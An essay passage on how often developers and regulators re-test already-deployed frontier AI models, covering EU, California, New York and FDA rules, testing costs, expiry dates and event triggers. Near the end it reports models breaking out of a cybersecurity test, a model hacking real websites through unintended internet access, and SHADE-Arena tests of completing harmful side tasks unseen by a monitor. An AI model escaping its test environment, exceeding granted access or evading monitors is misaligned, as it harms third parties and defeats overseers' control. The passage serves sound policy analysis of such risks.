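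These are all promises, and a six-month interval in a framework is not evidence that a company ran the tests. Companies also write and revise the frameworks themselves.

### What the law requires

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must include any foreseeable conditions that would make this explanation false.

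After release, the developer must monitor the model and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include a major change in how people use the model, a serious incident involving a similar model, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations or greatly improve evaluation methods. All of these can happen even if the model itself doesn't change. To make such an update, the developer repeats the risk assessment, including evaluations of the model.

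The Code also calls for an updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models. But the developer may skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies, tools and access have not changed since the last report. An unchanged model can therefore be exempt from the six-month schedule. It then needs a new assessment only if an event undermines the old one, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether that has happened. It is also debatable whether a new prompting technique changes a model's abilities or only reveals existing ones.

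US state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

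A company could review its framework every year, decide that the procedures are still sound, and never run another evaluation on a model from 2025. Neither law sets a deadline for retesting an unchanged model.

US rules for medical AI are stricter before release but leave a similar gap afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before anyone can sell them. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, including how it will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices.

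These rules suit products that change or visibly injure someone, but they don't generally require the maker of an unchanged device to repeat its accuracy tests on a schedule. The same sepsis model could become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, without any update that needed approval or any single injury that staff could trace to the software.

### Is frequent re-testing worth the cost?

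Developers have good reasons not to repeat every test every three months. The bioweapons trial took two days of each volunteer's time and needed experts to grade the plans. Rushed tests can miss abilities, as Anthropic found. A company that releases several models a year may also learn more by testing its newest and most capable one. By the time it finished a careful study of an old model, customers might have switched to a newer one.

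More frequent testing also catches new problems only somewhat sooner. If a problem appears at a random moment between two tests, the average wait until the next test is half the interval, or about three months with a six-month interval and six weeks with a three-month interval. Moving to the shorter interval therefore saves about six weeks on average and roughly doubles the cost. Neither schedule is fast enough for jailbreaks, which can spread within days, so it makes more sense to continually test the filters with attacks. For abilities that improve slowly with better tools, a thorough test every six months may be a better use of the money.

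The argument from rapid replacement is weaker, because releasing a new model doesn't stop people from using the old one. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, along with seven more recent models and a group of other old ones. Anthropic argues that nearly all of its other models are less capable than Opus 4.6, have fewer opportunities to do harm, or behaved much the same in tests. But a person who wants help with a weapon may prefer an older model with lighter protections to the most capable model with the best filters, as long as the older one is capable enough, and better elicitation could make it capable enough.

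Models with public weights stay in use even longer. Their developers can't withdraw downloaded copies, so a bad re-test result would not lead to a recall. Governments and security teams could still learn from it what attackers can now do with the model, and the developer could use the result in deciding whether to publish its next model.

A developer could limit the cost of retesting by rerunning cheap automated tests on every supported model, with current elicitation methods, and repeating human trials only for models whose results come close to a threshold. On the February figures, Haiku 4.5's virology result would deserve another look long before a result that was far from its threshold.

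### Expiry dates and triggers

A developer could put an expiry date on each safety result, after which nobody should rely on it without a new test. The main advantage is that the result lapses if the company does nothing, whereas under most current frameworks it stands until someone shows that it is wrong. A date is also easy for a regulator or customer to check. But any single date will come too late for some results and require needless retests of others, since a claim about jailbreaks goes out of date faster than one about how well a model answers chemistry questions.

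Event triggers avoid that problem by requiring a new test when there is a reason for one. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking a developer's safety argument to indicators that the developer keeps measuring, so that when one changes, the developer can see which parts of the argument need revision. A drift alarm on live traffic could be one such indicator.

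Anthropic's February report contains an early version of this idea. Anthropic lists conditions under which it expects its argument about sabotage to apply to future models, and events that would break each one. Some of the events concern new models, such as a fivefold increase in one kind of training or a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Others could occur while a model stays the same:

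- A major government comes to rely on an AI system in a way that would let it heavily influence high-stakes decisions.
- An AI model does nearly all the work in a critical safety or security role, and no human expert regularly reviews it closely enough to spot serious problems.
- Anthropic finds further weaknesses in its security that would make it easier to steal data or insert hidden flaws in its code.

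A number such as 60% is easy to apply. The other conditions require someone to notice the event and judge it serious enough, and that person usually works for the company that would pay for the new tests. An expiry date can prompt new tests even when nobody notices an event or wants to declare it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked roughly like this, with a new assessment due after a large rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever came first.

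Another company's failure may be the most useful trigger for re-examining past evaluations. After OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own past evaluations. Mowshowitz recounts that one evaluation had given a model unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents the model had hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed any of this when it ran the tests.
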